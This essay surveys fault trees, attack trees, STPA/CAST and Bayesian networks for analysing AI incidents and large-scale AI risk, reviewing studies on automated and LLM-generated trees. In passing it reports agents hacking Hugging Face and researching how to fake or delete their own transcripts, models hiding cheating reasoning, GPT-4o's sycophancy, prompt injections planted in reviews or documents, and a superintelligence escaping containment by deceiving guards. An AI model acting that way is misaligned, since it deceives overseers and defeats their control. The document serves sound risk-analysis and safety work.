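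Such work can be expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts and running experiments, and used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. They had to get a fuller set of transcripts after noticing gaps in the first set. They also found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, so even a complete set may be inaccurate.

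Ezell and colleagues say that investigators of agents need activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. For the accounting agent, they would need to know what the formatting tool returned each time, since a vague error message might have encouraged another attempt. Companies may not have kept such records. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that agents' memory systems may not preserve enough to trace an incident. Logs may also be gone by the time somebody complains, and people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in a study of generative-AI cloud services that the paper cites.

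If the evidence shows that the model decided to try again, the next question in the tree is why, and the answer depends on the model itself. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found that loops and inconsistent recovery from errors are among the common failures of agents. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it describes the behaviour without explaining it.

The model's written reasoning might help, but it is not a reliable record of what caused the action. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for reasoning about how to cheat, and the models learned to hide the behaviour. Investigators with full access can also examine the model's internal activity or look for the training data that influenced an answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats the results as indicators, not automatic proof of a cause. A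 company that rents its model from a provider can't use either method, so it has to change the inputs and see how the model responds.

For most repairs, the tree can stop at "the model keeps trying after an error", because a limit on calls works whatever makes the model retry. The deeper cause matters more to the model's developer, who may be able to correct the behaviour for every customer.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

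Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to fault trees. She argues that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that each worked as specified, so a search for failed parts will miss the cause. Her accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a matter of control. People, software and rules keep a system within safe limits by giving instructions and receiving feedback, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate.

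Two methods, STPA and CAST, are based on this model. Analysts use STPA before an accident and CAST after one. *STPA & AI Control* (Mylius, 2025) describes the steps of STPA: analysts define the losses to avoid, map who or what controls each part of the system, work out how each control action could become unsafe, and look for the causes. In CAST, they use a similar map and ask why each decision seemed right at the time to whoever made it.

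The accounting agent fits Leveson's argument well. The formatting tool may have correctly rejected an invalid record. The agent kept working on its task, the paid service answered every request, and the billing system may have reported the cost on schedule. An analyst looking for something broken might find only the corrupted value. A CAST analyst would ask who could have stopped the agent and what information they were getting. Those questions lead to the missing feedback about calls and costs.

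OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a harder case for trees because none of the training changes behind it was a fault by itself. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the update made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI explained that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the flattery when combined.

A leaf in a tree does not have to be a fault. The accounting agent's tree includes "the agent keeps trying" and "no limit stops the calls", and neither means that anything broke. An AND gate is a natural way to show events that cause harm only in combination. But a tree can't reveal an interaction that nobody thought to include. Analysts who combine the methods therefore use STPA or CAST to find the interactions, and a tree to work out which combinations are enough to cause the harm. Mylius likewise presents STPA as a complement to existing AI safety frameworks,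 mainly because it covers organisational and human causes that they often leave out.

This answers much of the objection, but some interactions fit a tree badly even after somebody has found them. In the accounting agent's loop, each failed attempt led to the next, but the tree shows the whole loop as the single event K. CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, lists the difficulty of capturing time among the method's drawbacks for AI systems. Gradual effects are also hard to represent. If OpenAI had made five changes and any three were enough to cause the flattery, the tree would have ten minimal cut sets, and it would still show flattery only as present or absent.

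For the accounting agent, a tree is probably the quicker way to find what to fix, while CAST is probably better for finding out why the company had not already fixed it. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two methods on the same AI incident, so the case for either rests mostly on argument and on experience in other industries. AI companies may not have been using either method in June 2025, since Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that the leading developers did not describe in detail any structured method for identifying hazards.

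### Few published investigations use trees

Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". The only fault-tree analysis they name is a 2024 demonstration by Mylius, a four-week project for a course on AI alignment that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. These causes are candidates for the second step of the procedure, but a short report seldom contains the evidence needed to rule any of them out.

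The largest collections of incidents use labels instead of trees. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, and that its editors can label them by harm, sector, cause of failure and other categories. Researchers can use these labels to count how often a cause appears, but the labels don't show whether two causes were both necessary or either was enough, as the gates of a tree do. Outsiders usually can't add this information later, because reporting is voluntary and, as Ezell and colleagues point out, companies rarely include sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning.

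## Building and checking trees by machine

An attack tree contains only the causes somebody thought of. Schneier recommended passing the tree to another person and continuing to extend it for months, but this works only if the next person knows something the first did not. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) points out that confidence in a hand-built tree depends heavily on the expertise of the team that built it. Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence with software that builds or checks trees.

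### How well people build trees

In *Threat Modeling* (2014), Adam Shostack writes that attack trees are very hard to create, and that trees for general use challenge even security experts. One reason is that analysts can't tell how many children a node should have, so they don't know when a branch is finished. He gives the example of a thief who pours liquid nitrogen on a safe and then hits it with a hammer, a method missing from Schneier's tree for opening a safe. Asking how somebody could open the safe without the combination may or may not bring this method to mind.

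Shostack recommends checking every node for other ways it could happen and comparing the tree with published lists of attacks. MATRA's trees for AI agents also draw on threat catalogues. Shostack also suggests marking an attack as impossible instead of deleting it, so that later readers know somebody considered it and can test whether it is impossible.

When Shostack wrote, the largest public set of such trees was about American elections. The team that built it collected threats from published work, brainstorming and its own research, then tried to arrange them into a tree in a group session. The session failed, and individuals had to arrange them instead. Schneier's advice still makes sense for finding attacks, because more people bring more ideas, but one person or a very close team may have to decide where each attack belongs.

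Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024) tested 25 students and researchers on attack-defence trees in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, which they describe as the first study of its kind. Most participants had no previous training in these trees, and all were asked to watch a short video first.

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
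| True-or-false questions about abstract pieces of tree | 78% |
| Yes-or-no questions about realistic trees | 91% |
| Extending realistic trees as instructed | 61% |

People can get about half of the true-or-false and yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so the gap between reading and writing is smaller than it looks. If people guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 57% of the answers in the first row and 81% in the second. Extending a tree was the only task on which the average score was not significantly above 60%, which two of the study's authors had set as sufficient.

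Nobody in the experiment built a whole tree. The instructions also specified which situation to add, such as a new way to burgle a house, so the scores measure whether people can correctly draw an attack they already know about, not how many they would think of by themselves.

### Generating a tree from a model of the system

SAFT-GT added attacks to a drone's fault tree automatically, but a safety expert had to draw the tree first. Other software derives the whole tree from a formal model, a precise description of what each part of a system can do. In *Automated Generation of Attack Trees*, Vigo, Nielson and Nielson (2014) demonstrated this on NemID, Denmark's national login system at the time.

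The analyst supplies a description of the system's programs, the messages that each one waits for, and the point that an attacker wants to reach. The software turns the description into rules and works backwards from that point:

1. Access to an account requires a login token.
2. The login applet (a small program that runs in the browser) issues a token in return for a valid certificate, or for an ID number, a password and a one-time password.
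3. The mobile login issues a token in return for an ID number and a PIN.

After simplification, the result is this tree:

```
Get access to the account (OR)
 |
 |-- Get a login token in some other way
 |
 |-- Present a valid certificate
 |
 |-- Log in through the applet (AND)
 |    |-- ID number
 |    |-- Password
 |    |-- One-time password
 |
 |-- Log in by mobile (AND)
      |-- ID number
      |-- PIN
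```

The software produced the tree in about a second. The tree shows that a thief who has the ID number and PIN never needs a one-time password, so making those passwords more secure protects only one of the routes. The method also makes changes easy to analyse. If a bank let customers log in with only a phone number, the analyst would add one program to the description, and the phone number by itself would be a minimal cut set of the new tree.

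Vigo and colleagues prove that the tree covers every attack that can reach the chosen point in the model. The first leaf, "some other way", stands for everything outside the model, much like the "unknown attack" leaves in Schneier's patent. Vigo and colleagues suggest that an analyst can ignore this leaf by giving it the highest possible cost. This assumes that the model leaves out nothing important, which the proof does not show.

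The model is also coarse. It records whether an attacker can present a certificate but not how they got it, so bribing someone for the certificate and breaking its encryption appear as the same leaf. An analyst who wants to compare those two attacks has to split that leaf by hand.

*Towards Synthesis of Attack Trees for Supporting Computer-Aided Risk Analysis* (Pinchinat, Acher and Vojtisek, 2014) generates attack trees for a military armoury. An expert describes the building, the actions an intruder can take and what each action changes. The software then finds every route without loops from the starting position to the weapons. In the paper's small example, the intruder is inside or outside, the door is open or closed, and the weapons cabinet is open or closed, which gives eight states. The full building has 17 elements, including doors, windows, guards and a camera, which would give more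 than 131,000 combinations even if each had only two states.

A plain list of routes would be complete but very hard to read, so the expert also has to say which actions belong together. For example, "open the room" covers typing the door code and forcing the lock, and is itself part of "enter the room". The software uses these groups as the nodes between the root and the leaves. Pinchinat and colleagues admit that the choice of groups is somewhat arbitrary, but it affects only how the attacks are arranged. The choice of actions matters more, because any action the expert leaves out as unrealistic will be missing from every attack.

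All the methods in *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* need some preparation of this kind, and somebody has to update the model whenever the system changes. Suppose the shop's model lists customers' messages and order notes as its refund chatbot's inputs, and a developer later lets the chatbot also read product reviews. The generated tree would still be complete for the old model, but it would not include an instruction planted in a review.

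### Trees written by language models

A language model can write a tree from source code or a few paragraphs of description, without a formal model of the system. The largest test among studies from 2024 to 2026 is in *ThreatForest* (2026), by Leo, Dykyi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the source code of seven sample applications, including a healthcare system and a chatbot. The model wrote twelve threats for each application and expanded them into 100 trees with about 17 steps each. A separate program labelled each step with the closest technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods.

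Three language-model raters scored the trees, and a fourth checked the scores and could only confirm or lower them. The trees averaged 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. The raters came from the same family as the model that wrote the trees, so they might miss the same attacks. A judge from another family usually gave scores within one level of theirs and scored the trees higher overall, so the scores are less likely to be the result of bias towards the raters' own family. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and the published scores do not come from human experts.

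The most common fault in the written threats was a reference to a component the application did not have. The ATT&CK labels were much worse: only 29% were judged defensible. In one tree, "an insider has permission to read the database" received the label for running code on a cloud service, although having permission is not an action. When Leo and colleagues had Claude name the techniques itself, 63% of the labels were defensible, so most of the trouble came from the labelling program.

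ThreatForest writes each tree separately, so a stolen account that helps with two attacks appears in two trees as if it were two different events. Anyone combining the trees for a calculation would first have to find these shared nodes. ThreatForest also calculates the probability that an attacker reaches each step, partly from how closely the step's wording matches its ATT&CK label. These figures are not measured probabilities, because similar wording is not evidence that an attack will succeed.

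The scores are a poor measure of missing branches. Leo and colleagues also asked the same model to do the whole job in one go, which cost $1.33 per application instead of $7.78. The resulting trees had 87 steps per application, compared with about 240 for the full process, but scored 0.59, only slightly below the full process's 0.64. Either the shorter trees left out many real attacks and lost few points for it, or much of the longer trees was padding. The raters scored completeness, but they had no list of real attacks to compare the trees with. Even the full process left gaps, since the chatbot had twelve threats but only nine trees.

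*Anticipating Adversary Behavior in DevSecOps Scenarios through Large Language Models* (Marín-Caballero, Betancourt Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4 and QwQ-32B, on an invented military supply system. Each model was given the system's context, its components and their safeguards, the attacker's goal and the root of the attack tree. An analyst then refined the tree with the model over several rounds.

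| Measure | GPT-4 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a suitable ATT&CK technique | 1 of 9 | 4 of 18 |
| Steps in a correct order | 100% | 100% |
| Commands, inputs and expected results given | 20 of 27 | 50 of 54 |
| Average of the three percentages | 62% | 72% |

The labels are worse than the averages suggest. Marín-Caballero and colleagues describe QwQ-32B's labels as reliable, but 14 of the 18 were wrong or missing. They also carried out one of the model's branches in a test environment and gained the predicted access, which is much stronger evidence for that branch than any rating. However, in their method, the analyst gives the model a published attack procedure when a branch needs exact steps. The test therefore shows that the model could turn a known attack into a working branch, but not that it could discover a new attack.

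*Using Retriever Augmented Large Language Models for Attack Graph Generation* (2024) describes a similar task, in which three models had to draw an attack graph from a report on hacked computer clusters. Only GPT-4 coherently captured both attack paths in the report. Here the evaluators could count missing paths because the report's writer had already identified both.

*SynAT* (2026) used a program to extract attack trees from programmers' discussions on Stack Overflow. Human analysts reviewing the trees for Huawei's security knowledge base accepted 102 of 121. They rejected six as hard to understand and 13 because the knowledge base already had those attacks. The small number of duplicates suggests that outside discussions can fill many gaps in a company's own list. However, the accepted trees describe attacks on software in general, so an analyst still has to work out which ones apply to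 a particular system.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is the newest model named in these studies. Stronger models have appeared since, so the results are a poor guide to how well the best models of December 2026 would write a tree. A fair test of a newer model would have it write a tree for a system with a known set of attacks, such as the routes that Vigo and colleagues' software found for NemID, and count how many it leaves out.

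### Testing a leaf with a model checker

A model checker is a program that explores every state a formal model can reach to find out whether a given statement always holds. In *From Attack Tree to Model Checker*, a workshop paper from November, Hussain, Dennis and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test the leaves of an attack tree with a model checker. They work on robots, and their example is a satellite that docks by itself, using a camera to estimate its pose (its position and orientation).

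One leaf of the tree is an attacker falsifying that estimate. An analyst first matches the leaf to an entry in CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, from a shortlist that the software draws up by comparing the wording. The matching entry is "content spoofing", which Hussain and colleagues write as a rule:

CanModify(a, r) ∧ Carries(ch, r) ∧ ¬Authenticated(ch) → IntegrityViolated(r)

In words, if attacker a can modify information r, channel ch carries that information, and nothing authenticates the channel, then the attacker can falsify the information. The rule applies to any system. To apply it to the satellite, the analyst replaces r with the pose estimate and ch with the camera's input channel. The software then checks each condition against a list of facts about the satellite. With no defences, all three conditions hold and the attack is possible. With authentication on the camera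 channel, the third condition fails, and the software reports this as the reason the attack is blocked.

This comparison covers only fixed facts. For attacks that depend on how the system behaves over time, the software turns the rule's effect into a property such as "the pose estimate is never falsified". The model checker, SPIN, then searches for a sequence of events that breaks the property, and any such sequence is an attack. A second property tests whether the attack's conditions can ever arise, because if they can't, the first property holds trivially. For a sequential AND gate, such as watching the camera channel and then spoofing it, a third property tests whether the second step can happen before the first.

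The camera result comes from the comparison of facts. Hussain and colleagues had already checked a hand-built model of the docking with SPIN, but they have yet to evaluate the automated method. The method can't cover the whole CAPEC catalogue, because only 349 of its 558 patterns list both the prerequisites and the consequences that a rule needs, and some of those don't fit the format.

The rules also need checking. The satellite's possible defences include a limit on the rate of messages over its radio link, which ought to help against flooding. But the printed rule for flooding has no condition about rate limits, so switching the limit on would not change the result, although cutting the attacker off from the link would.

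Any fact missing from the satellite's description counts as false. If the analyst leaves out the fact that an attacker can modify the pose estimate, that attack will appear blocked. Hussain and colleagues therefore report only that an attack is blocked under the listed facts, not that the system is "secure". For example, authenticating the camera channel would not help against someone who put a false docking marker in front of the camera, because the genuine camera would send a misleading picture.

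A model checker can't predict whether a language model will obey a planted instruction, but an analyst can use the checker to test the worst case. For the refund chatbot, the checker could let the language model approve any refund at any time and search for a way for a payment to go out without a human check. If it found none, the shop would know that neither a planted instruction nor a misread rule could cause an unchecked payment in the system as described.

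### Looking for missing branches

Software can also check a tree drawn by hand. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) compares each node with a formal model of the system. If the model contains a way to reach a node's goal that the node's children do not cover, the node needs another child.

In *Attack trees*, Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues (2019) extend the comparison to complete attacks and look for two kinds of error. An extra attack is in the tree but does not work on the system, while a missing attack works on the system but is not in the tree. In their example, a thief has to get past a door and switch off an alarm. An analyst whose own alarm switches off from outside might put the alarm first in a sequential AND gate. If the building's alarm controls are inside, the thief has to go through the door first, and the tree would miss that attack.

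Their software can check whether a tree covers a given attack. This could be useful after an incident, when investigators have a sequence of events and want to know whether the tree included it. Checking whether any attack is missing is harder. In theory, their method does this by repeating the first check. The result covers only attacks that are possible in the formal model, and they warn that the model may be too coarse.

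No method can show that a tree has every branch that matters in the real world, but analysts can roughly estimate how many are missing. Suppose two people separately list attacks on the refund chatbot. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's attacks. If they worked independently and all attacks were equally easy to find, the second person's 15 should also be about half of all the attacks, so the total would be about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five would be missing.

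The estimate is too low when both lists tend to miss the same attacks. Two runs of one language model might also produce 20 and 15 attacks but have 14 in common. The estimated total would then be 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21, the number the two runs found between them. The tree would look complete even if a person with different experience could have added ten more branches.

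## Trees for large-scale AI risk, and the turn to Bayesian networks

A chatbot that can only answer customers and issue refunds has a limited number of ways to cause harm. A general-purpose AI model can write software, answer questions about biology and act through many tools, so a tree of the harm it could do to a whole society is much harder to complete. Some researchers have drawn such trees anyway, while others have chosen Bayesian networks, in which one event's probability can depend directly on other events.

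### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree whose root is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the one scenario they considered, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and each version produces a more intelligent successor, a process called takeoff. The superintelligence then gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

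```
A superintelligence causes a global catastrophe (AND)
 |
 |-- It gains a decisive strategic advantage (AND)
 |    |-- Superintelligence through takeoff is possible
 |    |-- People create a seed AI
 |    |-- Containment fails
 |
 |-- It acts unsafely (AND)
      |-- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
      |-- It does not make its own goals safe
      |-- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely
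```

At this level of detail there is one minimal cut set, which contains all six conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent the root event. Further branches break down some of the conditions. For example, a seed AI could have a new design or be a digital copy of a human brain, which would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and simulating the brain. Many of the OR gates also have a catch-all child such as "other seed AI", which has the same purpose as the "unknown attack" leaves in Schneier's patent.

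Barrett and Baum wanted the tree to help people decide how to reduce the risk. They added five possible interventions, with arrows from each to the events it might influence. For example, review boards could stop dangerous projects, and enhancing human abilities could help people keep control during a slow takeoff, though not a fast one. Barrett and Baum also intended the tree to show which early events to monitor and where the main uncertainties lie.

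They did not estimate any probabilities, because many of the values were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have taken much more research. The branch on human attempts to make the AI's goals safe has 30 leaves in one version, so that branch alone would need many estimates.

In some places, Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI before launch, such as keeping its goals the same as it improves itself. If any one of the four would be enough for safety, the developers fail only if all four measures fail, so the gate is AND. If all four are needed, the developers fail if any one measure fails, so the gate is OR. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability.

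The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than the values on the leaves. If each of four measures has an independent 30% chance of failing, the AND gate gives 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, while the OR gate gives 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Reducing each measure's chance of failure to 20% would still leave the OR gate at about 59%, so finding out how the measures work together would be more useful than refining the 30% estimate.

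The gate under "containment fails" is unclear for a different reason. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" if people fail to contain the superintelligence, but in the next sentence they join the same two failures with "and". The gate must be AND, because a superintelligence that people have contained has no decisive advantage, and without a takeoff there is no superintelligence to contain.

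Anyone who adds probabilities to the tree also has to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. Barrett and Baum define a seed AI as one capable of becoming superintelligent, so if people create one, superintelligence through takeoff must be possible. If each of these conditions has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is also 50%, but multiplying the two probabilities would give 25%.

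The tree also depends on a moral assumption. For the purposes of the paper, Barrett and Baum assume that humanity's loss of control over its future is not a catastrophe in itself. Someone who disagrees would put the decisive strategic advantage at the root and remove the branch about unsafe actions. Containment would then still prevent the root event, but giving the AI safe goals would not.

### Why SaferAI decided against attack trees

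Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out catastrophes that people cause with the help of a less advanced AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. The project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, covered nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

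Murray and colleagues considered drawing an attack tree for a typical network of each kind of victim, but rejected the idea for three reasons. One network cannot represent a whole class, such as all small businesses, because AI may help attackers in different ways on different networks. Data are also sparse for specific network setups. Finally, experts might have to estimate an impossible number of values, including how the steps depend on each other.

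These are objections to the level of detail, not to AND and OR gates. MATRA's trees for the booking service avoid the problem of representing a class because they describe a single system whose tools and settings the analyst knows. SaferAI needed estimates for thousands of different victims, so it used a much coarser model:

Expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

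Suppose 100 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI increases each of these four factors by 50%, the damage rises to about $101 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5. A modest increase in every factor can therefore do more harm than a large increase in one.

To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into stages taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and stealing data. A scenario includes only those of the catalogue's 14 stages whose failure would stop the attack, so the attacker has to succeed at all of them, as at an AND gate. Where AI might help with some techniques more than others, they split a stage into techniques and combined their probabilities with one of three rules. In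 the table, one technique has a 40% chance of working and another, independent technique has a 30% chance.

| Rule | What the attacker needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both techniques have to work | 12% |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 58% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 40%, if they pick the better one |

SaferAI's models are therefore still small attack trees in part, with stages in place of detailed steps.

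The models account for AI's abilities using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for an AI to find, exploit or repair. Experts look at the hardest task an AI can solve and estimate what each factor would be if attackers had that AI. When a new AI comes out, a user can enter its benchmark results without consulting the experts again. This assumes that the benchmarks measure the skills that matter, which is doubtful for phishing because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

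### Nine experts and a simulation

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The model of this scenario has ten factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 estimates. Each estimate consists of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in that range, so a full set has 200 numbers. The experts gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again.

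Murray and colleagues report that the process takes weeks or months, even for this coarse model. For the other eight scenarios, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked for implausible values.

A simulation combines the estimates. In each run, the software picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Thousands of runs produce a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure. Using one expert per run matters because someone who expects AI to bring in many new attackers may also expect more of their attacks to succeed.

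Murray and colleagues compared the results with a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios. Stronger models have come out since October 2025, so the lower set of estimates is out of date.

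In the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts attributed this to the possibility that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found that the damage estimates also fell because the simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline did.

A narrower range can lower an average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is between $1 million and $20 million, with a best guess of $2 million, so the average is about $4.8 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls to $2 million. The expected damage more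 than halves, although the expert hasn't judged that AI makes a typical attack less harmful.

The ransomware scenario, which used human experts, helps check the simulated ones. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times as large as Claude's. If Claude was too cautious in the other scenarios as well, their totals are too low. But the human estimates may also be wrong. One expert estimated one factor at only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

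Some of the models' assumptions push the estimates up instead, namely that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their defences in response.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider the results more suitable for comparisons, such as working out which risks to deal with first. Even comparisons need care, because the narrow ranges may have reversed the direction of the result in the two scenarios where the damage fell.

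### What a Bayesian network adds

SaferAI represented each scenario as a Bayesian network so that the benchmark results could affect several stages at once. An invented example shows why this matters. An attack has three stages, and the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the attackers' AI is good at advanced hacking. Each stage has an 80% chance of success if the AI is good at it and a 20% chance if not.

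Averaged over the two possibilities, each stage succeeds half the time. A plain tree with three independent leaves under an AND gate therefore gives the attack a 0.5³, or 12.5%, chance of success. The network calculates each case separately and averages the results, which gives (0.5 × 0.8³) + (0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.26, or 26%. This is about twice the tree's figure because the same AI helps with all three stages.

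The network can also take in new evidence. This table gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

| What the analyst has learned | Plain tree | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12.5% | 26% |
| Tests show that the AI is good at hacking | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Tests show that it is not | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| The attackers have completed the first stage | 25% | 52% |

In the last row, success at the first stage raises the chance that the AI is good at hacking from 50% to 80%, which makes the other two stages more likely to succeed. The tree reflects only that the first stage is over.

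An analyst could change the tree's leaves by hand after each discovery, or add the AI's ability as a shared node. The network handles both in one model, and it can also represent partial influences. An AND gate is equivalent to a table that gives a node a 100% chance of happening if all its children happen and 0% otherwise. A Bayesian network allows any probabilities in that table, so it can represent any attack tree with AND and OR gates, but many networks cannot be rewritten as simple trees.

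The network needs more estimates than the tree. The tree needs three values, while the network needs seven, one for the AI's ability and two for each stage. If each stage also depends on whether the victim has strong defences, each needs four values and the total rises to 14. A stage with ten yes-or-no influences would need 1,024 values alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, warns of this exponential growth. It also points out that five uncertain values form ten pairs that could be correlated, while ten values form 45. Most current models assume that their values are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

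Murray and colleagues limited the number of estimates their networks needed by making each stage depend only on the previous stage and one benchmark. The networks can estimate whether a whole attack will succeed, but they cannot calculate the chance of success at one stage given success at another, as in the last row of the table. Choosing broad stages reduced the number of estimates, while using a network increased it. Their third reason for rejecting attack trees therefore supports using a coarser model, but not a Bayesian network.

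Like an attack tree, a standard Bayesian network cannot have arrows that form a loop, so neither diagram can easily show attackers changing their methods, defenders responding and the attackers changing again.

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

The experts at the workshop disagreed about which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk. According to *Open Problems*, the methods behind the Reactor Safety Study work when engineers can identify most of the ways a system could fail. They suit language models poorly because the models' reasoning is opaque, their errors can be hard to spot, and people use them in situations their developers did not plan for.

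Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, identify two further difficulties for fault trees. Engineers can divide a power grid into transformers, circuit breakers and transmission lines, each with its own failure rate, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also achieve its objective in a way its designers did not anticipate, creating a route to failure that was not in the tree.

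Their method starts with a broad search for hazards, organised under four headings:

- what the system can do;
- what specialist knowledge it has;
- what tools, access and surroundings it works with;
- which parts of society or the natural world it could harm.

Assessors take one item at a time, such as knowledge of cybersecurity, and imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same. They then ask what new harm would become possible, whether from the system doing something well, such as planning an effective attack, or from doing something badly. They also look at combinations of items, since an AI with knowledge of cybersecurity is more dangerous if it has privileged access to a network.

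Assessors next trace the routes from these hazards to harm. They can work forwards with event trees or backwards with fault trees, so Wisakanto and colleagues keep fault trees as one tool among several. In one of their examples, a prompt injection in a planted document makes an AI system send private data to an outsider. They suggest Bayesian networks for groups of routes that affect each other.

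They recommend estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as powers of ten, because precise figures would suggest knowledge that nobody has. But the bands widen quickly when an assessor combines them. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three is anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. An assessor could give the whole route a single narrower band, but that would rely on intuition about how the steps combine, which the breakdown was meant to clarify.

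Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a system with many possible uses, and the four headings make assessors less likely to overlook a whole category of harm. But the specific hazards listed under the headings are only examples, so assessors have to add those that apply to their own system. *Open Problems* describes the method as robust and defensible, but this assessment is not independent because Wisakanto co-wrote that paper.

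A Bayesian network does not solve this problem either, because somebody still has to think of every event in it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot deal with an entirely new kind of AI-enabled attack.

How much a missing branch matters depends on how people use the result. *Open Problems* suggests that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, since they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Suppose a regulator will accept a 2% chance of a disaster, and the routes in a developer's model add up to 1%. The model does not show that the system is acceptable, because the missing routes could add more than another percentage point. It may still show which safeguard would reduce the known risk the most. The 1% is a lower bound only if the developer has not overestimated the probability of the routes in the model.

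The best argument for using a tree despite the gaps is that it shows where people disagree. Suppose one person gives each of Barrett and Baum's six conditions an 80% chance, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Another person agrees about five of the conditions but puts the chance that containment fails at 1%, which lowers the total to about 0.3%. The tree lets them trace the 80-fold difference between their estimates to containment, so they know what to discuss. Murray and colleagues give the same reason for publishing their uncertain figures.

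Breaking an outcome into conditions can also make it look less likely than it is. If twelve conditions must all hold and each has an 80% chance, the outcome has only a 7% chance. That is correct if the twelve conditions are separate, but not if the analyst has split six conditions in two and left every chance at 80%. Each half should instead get about 89%, so that the two together still come to 80%.

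Missing causes are less of a problem near the top of Barrett and Baum's tree than at the bottom. A superintelligence has to gain enough power to cause the catastrophe, whatever made its goals unsafe, so effective containment would protect even against causes that nobody had listed. Barrett and Baum cite several ways a superintelligence might escape containment, such as deceiving its guards or pretending to malfunction so that they switch the containment off, but they cannot know whether it would find others.

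*Open Problems* recommends comparing the results of several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the damage but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, the ranking is more trustworthy. This works best when different people build the models, because the models are then less likely to share the same gaps.

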